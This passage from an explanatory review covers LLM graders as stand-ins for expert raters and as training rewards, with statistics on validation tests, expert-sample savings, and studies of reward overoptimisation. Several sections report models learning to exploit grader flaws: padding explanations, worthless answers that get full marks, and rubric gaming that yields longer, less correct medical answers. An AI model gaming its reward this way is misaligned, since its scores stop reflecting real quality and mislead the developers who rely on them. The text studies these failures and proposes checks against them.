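| A | 25 | 27 | 48 | Yes |
| B | 20 | 40 | 40 | No |
| C | 38 | 22 | 40 | Yes |

The grader beats two of the three experts and passes. It beats expert A, even though A was closer slightly more often, because the margin allows the grader to be a little worse. Without the margin it would beat none of them, since even its lead over C would not be statistically significant after the correction for multiple tests.

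The result therefore depends heavily on the margin. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every grader failed with a margin below 0.05 and passed with one above 0.3. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers, since replacing an expert saves the most money. They say the choice should also reflect how serious mistakes would be, which could call for a smaller margin with experts, because people tend to hire experts when mistakes are serious. Whoever runs the test still has to weigh the savings against the harm from mistakes, but setting a margin makes that judgment explicit.

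### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, images of skin lesions and the SummEval news summaries. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except SummEval and MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons. Two models passed on samples from SummEval when the prompt included four examples with human ratings.

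The table shows some of the results with a plain prompt.

| Dataset and grader | Correlation among people | Grader's correlation with people | Share of people beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of prompts, GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.46 | 92% |
| SummEval, GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0% |
| Skin lesions, GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0% |
| Skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.73 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.46 was enough on one dataset and 0.67 was too low on another, because the test compares the grader with people on the same task. On the skin lesion dataset, a correlation difference of only 0.06 separated outperforming none of the people from outperforming all of them.

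A grader can also pass the test by usually giving the most common rating. On SummEval, Mistral-7B's correlation with the experts was only 0.12, but the model passed on one of the four qualities, factual consistency. Calderon and colleagues explain that the experts gave 89% of summaries the top mark for consistency and Mistral gave it about as often, while the other models gave it only about 30% of the time. A grader that accepted nearly every proof could pass the test in the same way if nearly all the proofs were good. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare ratings more weight when the ratings are this uneven.

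Developers can also pass the test by trying enough graders. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to the grading of student answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of the 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed, but only 42% of all 5,787 combinations did. With about 56 combinations for each criterion, some of the best ones may have passed by luck. A developer who picks a grader this way should test it again on new items.

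### Is matching an average rater enough?

Beating half of the raters means little if the raters are poor. If three reviewers judge code almost at random, a grader can match them without being good. Calderon and colleagues reply that disagreement among raters makes their test harder to pass, because it is harder to show who is closer to the rest. This is a partial defence, since GPT-4o-mini beat 12 of the 13 people who rated prompts even though those people's ratings correlated at only 0.41.

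*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related test that does not need the same people to rate every item. The test takes three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the grader's, and checks that disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. In simulations, a grader that answered at random sometimes passed when agreement among people was below 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha, but never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha among people is at least 0.2.

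With that condition, passing does seem to be related to accuracy. One of Omar and colleagues' 20 datasets, a set of small photographs, has known correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across all the datasets, 35% of the pairings of a model with a dataset passed with a standard prompt, and 47% with the best prompt for each model. But recognising a cat in a photograph is much easier than finding a gap in a proof, and people who rate photographs rarely all make the same mistake.

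Shared mistakes are a bigger problem for both tests. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal grader under their test gives the majority verdict, or the average score, of the people who rated the item. Finding an error that all the experts missed therefore counts against a grader.

Passing also shows only that the grader could replace one member of a panel. Developers often want to replace the whole panel, and a grader that only matches one rater would be clearly worse than the average of several.

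### Using a grader to stretch expert ratings

A developer who wants a model's average score can have the grader score every output and have experts score a random sample. The developer can then use the average difference between the grader's and experts' scores on that sample to correct the grader's overall average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

Let f be the grader's score for an item and y the expert's. If the grader scores N items and experts score n of them, the estimate is

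(1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ)

The first sum covers all N items and the second covers the n items that experts scored. Suppose a grader accepts 40% of a model's 2,000 proofs. Experts check 100 of them and accept 33, while the grader accepts 42 of the same 100. The grader's acceptance rate is nine points too high on this sample, so the estimate is 40% − 9% = 31%. This is lower than the experts' 33% because the grader accepted more of the sample (42%) than of all the proofs (40%), which suggests that the sample was slightly better than the rest.

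The estimate is unbiased even if the grader is bad. On average, the first part equals the grader's mean score and the second equals the experts' mean minus the grader's, so the grader's mean cancels out. But if the grader's scores are as spread out as the experts' and correlate with them at less than 0.5, the estimate is less precise than the experts' average alone.

The developer can avoid this by giving the grader a weight, λ:

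estimate = ȳₙ + λ(f̄_N − f̄ₙ)

Here ȳₙ and f̄ₙ are the experts' and the grader's averages on the sample, and f̄_N is the grader's average on everything. A weight of 1 gives the previous formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. If N is very large, f̄_N has almost no random error and the variance of the estimate is

[Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, f) + λ² Var(f)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(y, f)/Var(f). Substituting that value gives

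Var(y)(1 − r²) / n

where r is the Pearson correlation between the grader's and the experts' scores. With experts alone, the variance would be Var(y)/n, so the grader multiplies it by 1 − r². The same precision then takes only 1 − r² times as many expert ratings.

| Correlation r | Expert ratings needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.8 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 19 |

A correlation of 0.7 between the grader and the experts roughly halves the number of expert ratings needed, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to about a fifth. Dorner and colleagues prove that when both the experts and the grader give yes-or-no verdicts, no other unbiased method can do better from the same random sample.

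This is one use for which correlation is the right statistic. It doesn't reflect how severe a grader is or how much it stretches the scale, but the expert sample and the weight correct for both. Raw agreement is much less informative here, because when nearly all the proofs are good, a grader can agree with experts on most of them by chance without reducing the amount of expert grading needed.

The r in the formula is the correlation across single answers from the model that the developer is evaluating. ProofAutoGrader's correlations for single proofs were about 0.7, which suggests a twofold saving. Using its system-level correlation of 0.93 instead would suggest a sevenfold one. A correlation for single answers can also be too high if it pools strong and weak models, because part of it comes from the grader telling the models apart. As with Fiedler's correction, the developer needs a separate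 expert sample for each model.

Noise in the experts' ratings also limits the saving. If one expert rates each item and the reliability of a single expert is 0.453, even a perfect grader would have an r² of only 0.453, so the developer would need 55 expert ratings instead of 100.

### When the model is better than the grader

Dorner and colleagues prove a stricter limit for models that are at least as good as their grader. It applies when three conditions hold:

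- The experts and the grader both give yes-or-no verdicts.
- The grader agrees with the experts on at least half of the model's answers.
- This agreement rate is no higher than the share of the model's answers that are right, so the grader makes at least as many mistakes as the model.

Under these conditions, r² cannot exceed 0.5, so the grader can at most halve the number of expert ratings needed, no matter how many answers it scores.

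Suppose 90 of a model's 100 proofs are correct and the grader makes 10 mistakes. The grader is most useful if all 10 mistakes are rejections of good proofs. It then rejects those 10 along with the 10 bad ones, so every accepted proof is correct, but a rejected proof is as likely to be good as bad. This gives an r² of 0.44, so the developer still needs 56 expert ratings instead of 100. If the grader's 10 mistakes were instead to accept the 10 bad proofs, it would accept every proof and be no help.

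The fivefold saving is consistent with this limit because it requires a grader that makes far fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues also show that if the grader's error rate is e times the model's, the saving is at most a factor of 2/e. For a fivefold saving, e can be at most 0.4, so if the model gets 30% of problems wrong, the grader can misjudge at most 12% of the model's answers.

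In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the saving was below twofold in almost every case, and often well below. The experiments used multiple-choice questions, with another model's answers as the answer key, and chatbot comparisons judged by GPT-4. When graders gave yes-or-no verdicts, the saving reached twofold only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the grader express uncertainty increased the saving somewhat, but it stayed below twofold for models better than the grader.

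The limit matters less when grading is easier than solving the problem, for instance because the grader has a reference solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had one in Grayzel's study and disagreed with experts on about 13% of the proofs in the DeepMind benchmark, while the models that wrote the proofs failed 66% of the time. The limit does not apply here, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts correlated with the experts' at about 0.72, so the saving would still be only about twofold.

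That saving would probably shrink as models improve. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the same error rates when grading a model 95% of whose proofs were correct, most of the proofs it rejected would be correct. r² would fall to about 0.14, and a developer would need 86 expert ratings instead of 100.

Relying on the grader alone would be even worse for such models. Dorner and colleagues give the example of a grader that answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks other models against its own answers. If those models get right every question the grader gets right, and some that it gets wrong, the best model will disagree with the grader most often, and the grader will rank the models in reverse order.

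### How many expert ratings to collect

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns these savings into a way to plan a study. The developer first works out how many expert ratings would be enough without a grader, n*. With N items scored by the grader, the number of expert ratings needed is

n = N(1 − r²) / (N/n* − r²)

Suppose n* is 200 and r² is 0.7, so r is about 0.84. With 2,000 items scored by the grader, 65 expert ratings are enough. With only 400 items, the developer needs 93. Scoring more items always helps, but n never falls below n*(1 − r²), which is 60 here. A grader with an r of 0.7, closer to that of the proof graders, would require 108 expert ratings with 2,000 items.

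The developer can reduce the number of expert ratings slightly further by having experts rate more of the work that the grader judges less accurately. In one of Kim's examples, r² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan uses 94 expert ratings, 33 for the first half and 61 for the second. Sampling both halves equally would take about 101.

The main risk is overestimating r. Developers usually estimate it from a small pilot study. If they plan for an r² of 0.7 when the true value is 0.49, their 65 expert ratings will be worth about 124 ratings instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value. The method also treats the experts' ratings as correct, so it can't remove a mistake that all the experts make.

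Estimating an average this way requires no fixed threshold for agreement. A grader with an r of 0.5 reduces the number of expert ratings needed by a quarter, and one with an r of 0.3 reduces it by about a tenth. But the method corrects only the average, not the grader's verdict on each proof or patch, so it does not help a developer who needs to accept or reject them one at a time.

For those decisions, Li and colleagues suggest letting the grader handle routine cases and sending uncertain or high-stakes ones to experts. A team could, for example, send experts every proof on which several graders disagree. But in Grayzel's study, all three graders passed the same 45 bad proofs, so this rule would not have sent any of those to an expert.

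## Why a grader that agrees with experts can fail as a training reward

Premise 5 is that a grader still agrees with experts when developers train a model to score well with it. Such training makes the model produce more of the answers that the grader overrates, and how much harm this does depends on the kind of errors the grader makes.

### When a high correlation is enough

Picking the best of n answers is the simplest way to optimise a grader's score, and it is easier to analyse than training. Suppose the answers' scores and their true quality are jointly normal with correlation r. This means that both follow a bell curve and that a scatter plot of one against the other forms an even oval. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, answers with a score of s have an average quality of rs. The average quality of the top-scoring answer is therefore

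r × E[max(Z₁, …, Zₙ)]

where the Zs are independent draws from a standard bell curve. With 100 answers, the expected maximum is 2.51. A perfect grader would pick an answer 2.51 standard deviations above average, and a grader with a correlation of 0.9 would pick one 2.26 above average. In this case the grader delivers 90% of the possible gain however many answers there are, and a larger choice always helps.

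Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain this case by treating the score as the sum of quality and independent noise. The top answer scored highest partly by luck, so its score exaggerates its quality. Each extra point of score adds, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of quality. This fraction equals r², so with a correlation of 0.9, 81% of any increase in the score is real. (It is 81% and not 90% because the noise also widens the spread of the scores.) A developer who reads progress off the score will be too optimistic, but a higher score still means better answers.

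Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that quality can keep rising without limit even if the grader's errors don't follow a bell curve, as long as the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge errors are less rare, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average score while its answers are no better than before. The scores of two reward models they examined looked light-tailed, and a grader with a top mark of 7 cannot make unlimited errors anyway. The independence assumption is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues expect real graders to violate it.

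### When one rare flaw is enough to break it

Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets full marks. The grader makes this error only on bad answers, so the error depends on quality. A validation sample of 300 answers would contain no such answer with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or 0.74, so the developer would probably miss the flaw. But a search over 1,000 answers would include at least one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.63, and would then be likely to choose it.

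The table adds this flaw to the previous example, with flawed answers assumed to be 3 standard deviations below average in quality but to outscore every ordinary answer. The numbers are the average quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Answers to choose from | Perfect grader | Correlation 0.9, no flaw | Same grader with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.34 |
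| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | −0.82 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | −3.00 |

The flaw hardly matters when the grader chooses from ten answers, but when it chooses from 10,000, it almost always picks a worthless one. Yet if full marks are 4 standard deviations above the average score, the flaw lowers the correlation across all answers only from 0.90 to about 0.88, which is too small a drop for a developer to reject the grader.

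Training can do more damage than a search because it makes the flaw more common, so the grader rewards it more often.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that wrong rewards have a negligible effect on training if they apply only to answers that the model is very unlikely to give at the start. But the guarantee covers a fixed length of training, and the maximum initial probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that length grows. A developer can't use it to determine whether an initial probability of 1 in 1,000 is low enough.

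### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in experiments at OpenAI in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold standard". They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold-standard score.

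They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 answers. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold-standard score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes the initial gain and β the later loss. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

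Independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce a fall, so the graders must have had some other kind of error. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the graders' training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a grader may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger graders and more training data reduced the problem. A larger language model did not make it worse, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. All the graders were small by current standards. The gold standard was also a model, so the experiments could not show errors that it shared with the graders.

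How much optimisation a grader can support depends on how much data trained it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. Both their theory and their results suggest that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes log M, further optimisation brings no more gain and risks a loss. Collecting more labels helps only slowly. Where the data are the limit, doubling the gain would mean raising M to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

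### A correlation that holds only for the original model

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a particular base model, the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a model optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than this base model. The definition is narrow, since it excludes a model that raises its proxy score with no change in quality.

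In one example, a model controls some of the cars in a traffic simulation. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A model that optimises average speed parks its cars on the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moves freely and everyone behind the parked cars waits indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so it did not affect the correlation between speed and commute time in human-like driving.

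Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on what happens to the true reward:

ΔR/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ΔP/σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here ΔR and ΔP are the changes in true and proxy reward compared with the base model, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base model. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the base model's. It grows fastest when the new model often does things that the base model rarely did. An answer whose probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 adds about 250 to χ².

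For best-of-n, the χ² in this limit is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With the bell-curve scores from the first example and a correlation of 0.9, choosing from 10 answers is guaranteed to raise quality by at least 0.71 standard deviations, but choosing from 100 is guaranteed only not to lower it by more than 0.61. To rule out a loss, the correlation would have to be about 0.93 for 100 answers and 0.99 for 1,000. Most graders will do better than this worst case, but a correlation alone cannot show that they will.

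The limit also suggests a remedy, subtracting from the proxy reward a penalty that grows with χ². A better correlation allows a weaker penalty. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs in each of five settings.

| Setting | Base model | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
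| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In every setting the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, but optimising the proxy alone led to a lower true reward than the base model's. The penalty prevented this. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer with only a proxy could not identify. Only the chatbot setting used a learned grader, and the improvement over the base model there was small.

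### Which flaw will a model find?

These results show that a grader's flaws can matter far more in training than in validation, but not which flaws will matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found a way to predict this before training. A model can learn to use a flaw only if it sometimes produces the flawed answer and the grader accepts it. They therefore define a flaw's exposure as the expected number of rewarded answers per training step:

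exposure = N × p × f

where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the model's answers that contain the flaw, and f is the share of those that the grader accepts.

Lyu and colleagues used N = 256 in their runs. Suppose the model produces one flaw in 0.2% of its answers and the grader accepts it 90% of the time, while the model produces another flaw in 3% of its answers and the grader accepts it only 40% of the time. The first flaw has an exposure of about 0.5 and the second about 3.1. Lyu and colleagues predict that the model will exploit the second flaw, even though testing the grader alone would suggest the first.

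Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The graders were seven models that compared each answer with the correct one. The flaws were 14 kinds of response without any real work, such as meaningless text or an unsupported claim to be correct. The model produced these by itself only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data at different rates.

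The model learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the grader accepted most often in 6 of the 12 runs, and the one the model produced most often in 2.

Lyu and colleagues also measured how well each statistic separated exploited flaws from unexploited ones. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploited flaw ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5.

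| Statistic measured before training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| How often the grader accepts the flaw | 0.937 |
| How often the model produces the flaw | 0.847 |
| The grader's overall accuracy | 0.379 |

Accuracy was worse than chance at predicting which graders a model would exploit, because models exploited the more accurate graders somewhat more. In one comparison, the same three starting models were trained with each of two graders, whose accuracies were 0.979 and 0.933. All three models exploited the more accurate grader, and only one exploited the other. The more accurate grader accepted one of the flaws on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate one. Ordinary answers rarely contain such flaws, so accuracy on ordinary answers barely measures whether a grader accepts them.

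The AUROC of 0.379 understates the value of accuracy. It covers only four graders, and because each grader has a single accuracy, accuracy can't distinguish between the 14 flaws in a run. The rate at which the grader accepts each flaw is a closer comparison for exposure, and exposure improved on it only modestly. One grader accepted each flaw on fewer than 1 problem in 200, and no model learned to exploit that grader.

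Accuracy can matter a good deal when graders differ more widely in it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against eight graders, in 12 pairings, on school mathematics problems. Before training, the probability that a grader scored a right answer above a wrong one ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. Late in training, the best grader accepted about half of the model's wrong answers and the worst accepted nearly all of them. The correlation between a grader's initial ability and how badly the model fooled it was −0.69, but with so few pairings the interval is wide (−0.94 to −0.14). The graders in the runs by Lyu and colleagues were all at least 93% accurate, which left little room for accuracy to make a difference.

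Exploitation happened only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each answer according to how many standard deviations its score is above the group's average. If a flawed answer is the only one of eight that the grader accepts, it gets a reward of about 2.5. If the grader accepts seven of the eight, each accepted answer gets about 0.35. A flawed answer therefore gets the largest reward on problems the model can't solve correctly, which are also the problems for which developers most want a learned grader.

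The results qualify the rare-flaw calculation, because a flaw that a search over 1,000 answers would probably find might not take hold in a short training run. No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of a main run. A flaw that appears in 1 out of 1,000 answers and that the grader always accepts would have an exposure of only 0.26 rewards per step. In the main runs, flaws were rewarded between 234 and 804 times before they took hold. At the lower exposure, this would take roughly 900 to 3,100 steps, or fewer if the flaw became more common along the way.

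The deliberate seeding is the main limit of the study. In the main runs, flawed responses replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the three runs without seeding showed no exploitation. Exposure still predicted the right flaw in six further runs in which flawed responses made up less than 4% of the examples. But the study used one small model and only flaws that other researchers had already described. A larger model may produce flaws that nobody has listed, and developers cannot calculate exposure for those. Exposure also predicts only the first flaw, and in several runs the model later switched to another that the grader accepted more often.

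### Why over-generous graders do more damage

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which a program can calculate the true quality of each answer exactly. Artificial access rules allow or block an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool it tries to use and the user's role. A model has to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. The program works out which features those are and scores each explanation for naming them and leaving out the others.

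They then made seven kinds of faulty grader and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each. Training on the exact score raised true quality from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One faulty grader checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. An explanation that names every feature always passes this check, and the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training named eight features when only three mattered. The grader's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

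Arunkumar and colleagues measure each grader's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. The grader that missed padding had a selection error of 0.208. If scores and quality are jointly normal with correlation r, the selection error is arccos(r)/π, so a grader with a correlation of 0.9 ranks about 14% of pairs in the wrong order. Selection error is useful because training depends on which attempts score higher than others.

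They also recorded whether each grader scored explanations too high or too low on average. For the same amount of selection error, over-generous graders did about 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones (interval 1.7 to 7.3). An over-generous grader rewards something bad that the model can learn to do, so training moves towards it. Withholding reward from good work wastes feedback, but it doesn't reward the model for doing something bad.

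This ratio counts only the error in training steps where the grader gave different scores to attempts at the same problem. Without that adjustment, the difference is much less clear. A second generous grader and a harsh, noisy one had similar selection errors (0.132 and 0.143) and lowered final quality by similar amounts (about 0.18 and 0.21), but the generous grader gave the model usable feedback in only half the steps.

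The two kinds of damage also look different to a developer. The harsh grader's low scores are a reason to investigate, but the generous graders' scores were nearly perfect.

When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the study with different software and a second model, the effects went in the same direction but differed in size. Training with the grader that missed padding lowered quality by about 0.22 points in the first set of runs and by between 0.02 and 0.10 points in the second. They tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

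### Errors that do little harm

Some faulty graders in the same study did no measurable damage. Two models trained with a grader that used an outdated copy of the access rules finished at 0.875 and 0.840, compared with 0.905 and 0.838 for the two trained on the exact score. The outdated grader scored explanations far too low but mostly ranked them correctly. Algorithms like GRPO compare each attempt with others at the same problem, so subtracting two points from every score doesn't affect training. A grader that is too severe can therefore be harmless in training even if its pass or fail decisions are unreliable.

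Using a language model as the grader also did no harm. Its selection error was 0.090, its scores were slightly low on average, and the model trained with it finished at 0.865. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and the grader only had to identify which features an explanation named, which is much easier than grading a proof.

Random errors also seem fairly harmless. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write code while randomly flipping some of the verdicts. The best test score during training was 0.892 when 5% of good and 5% of bad programs got the wrong verdict, 0.869 when 30% of each did, and 0.781 at 50%, where the verdicts carry no information. Raising the error rate from 5% to 30% therefore removed about a fifth of the gain over uninformative verdicts. These are mostly single runs, and reporting the best score from each makes the losses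 look smaller.

Systematic grading errors have less predictable effects on training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) introduced such errors into the grading of a fairly simple task. Some only slowed learning, some stopped it early and some made performance collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict which would happen.

Some grading errors can help training. Suppose a model writes a half-finished proof in 50% of its attempts and a complete one in 1%. If the grader correctly gives half marks to unfinished proofs, training may make unfinished proofs more common long before it finds the complete ones. Shang and colleagues prove that a grader that wrongly gave unfinished proofs no marks could speed up learning. This error would lower the grader's correlation with experts and improve the result of training.

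### What to measure besides correlation

Agreement statistics predict training results poorly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relationship between a grader's accuracy and the performance of the model it trained. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar result in rubric training, where a small grader trained a better model than a larger one did.

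Before training, developers should measure the grader on answers from the model they plan to train. The selection error among answers to the same problem is more informative than a correlation across all problems. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) similarly tests whether a code grader can pick the one correct program from a list and rank the whole list, because accuracy on pairs only weakly predicts how useful a grader will be. Shang and colleagues adjusted ranking accuracy for how harmful each mistake would be, which usually improved its predictions, though they could still be weak. Developers should also check whether the grader tends to score answers too high or too low, and worry more if it scores them too high.

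The spread of the scores also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a model can learn slowly from a grader that ranks answers accurately if the grader gives all of the model's answers nearly the same score. Correlation stays the same when the gaps between scores shrink in proportion, so it can't be used to detect this problem. The spread also depends on the model being trained, so the best grader for one model may not be the best for another.

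Developers can estimate a grader's exposure to a known flaw by counting how many examples of it the grader accepts and how often the model produces it in a few thousand answers. Flaws with high exposure are worth fixing first, but fixing them may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that a model had exploited in an earlier run, the model exploited another one 10 to 20 steps later.

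Catching a grader's unknown flaws requires checks during training, and the grader's own scores cannot reveal those flaws. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing a situation where every answer the grader accepts is correct with one where some of those answers are wrong. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same record, and no analysis of that record can distinguish them without new information about which answers are correct.

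This is easy if an answer key exists. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) hid the key from the grader and used it to check all 25,600 answers a small model gave during each training run. The model's average reward never exceeded its true accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking. This is much better evidence for premise 5 than a correlation measured before training, although it applies only to that grader and model.

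For proofs and code quality, experts have to do the checking, but finding a flaw can take far fewer ratings during training than before it. Before training, experts must rate about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding a flaw that occurs in 1 answer out of 1,000. Once training has made the same flaw appear in 5% of answers, 60 ratings are enough. A developer could therefore have experts grade 60 fresh answers at regular points in a run and stop if the grader's scores rise while the experts' do not. Adding some of the highest-scoring answers would help, because an exploited flaw is most likely to appear there. These checks will still miss a flaw that deceives the experts too.

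## What happened when models were trained against a learned grader

The most direct test of premise 5 is to train a model with a learned grader while other graders or experts score its answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues ran this test at the data company Scale AI, with a weak grader and a strong one, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### A weak grader and a strong one

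Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria, and the grader marked each criterion as met or not met. The reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

The graders were chosen by comparing several candidates with a reference panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The graded answers came from the model before training, as in most validation studies. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of each.

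The panel then scored answers throughout training, with no influence on the reward. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated an exploitation rate, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject it. If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

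| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no rise |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no rise |

The scores GPT-4o-mini gave rose steeply in both subjects, while the panel's scores for the same answers rose much less and then levelled off. GPT-OSS-120B's scores stayed close to the panel's. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B before training, and about seven times as many during training. Training seems to have widened the gap between the graders, though the two comparisons use slightly different panel rules.

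The exploitation rate could rise even if the model had learned no new way to fool the grader. A grader that makes random errors will credit some criteria at one checkpoint that it did not credit at an earlier one, and these count as new credits. Once the model stops improving, such errors make up a larger share of the new credits, which could push the rate up.

HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gives better evidence of harm. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination only once, but they repeated the medical run with the weak grader on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose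 by about 25 points.

They sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36%, a grader had accepted only part of what a criterion required, such as a drug without its dose. In 35%, it had credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it had accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The stronger of the two graders made fewer errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

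### Meeting the rubric with worse answers

Training with the strong grader had another problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel models to compare the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it.

The models also rated the answers on five qualities, from 1 to 7, without the rubric.

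| Quality | Change after training with the strong grader |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and made more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations, and they did not test the explanation by training a model on reweighted rubrics.

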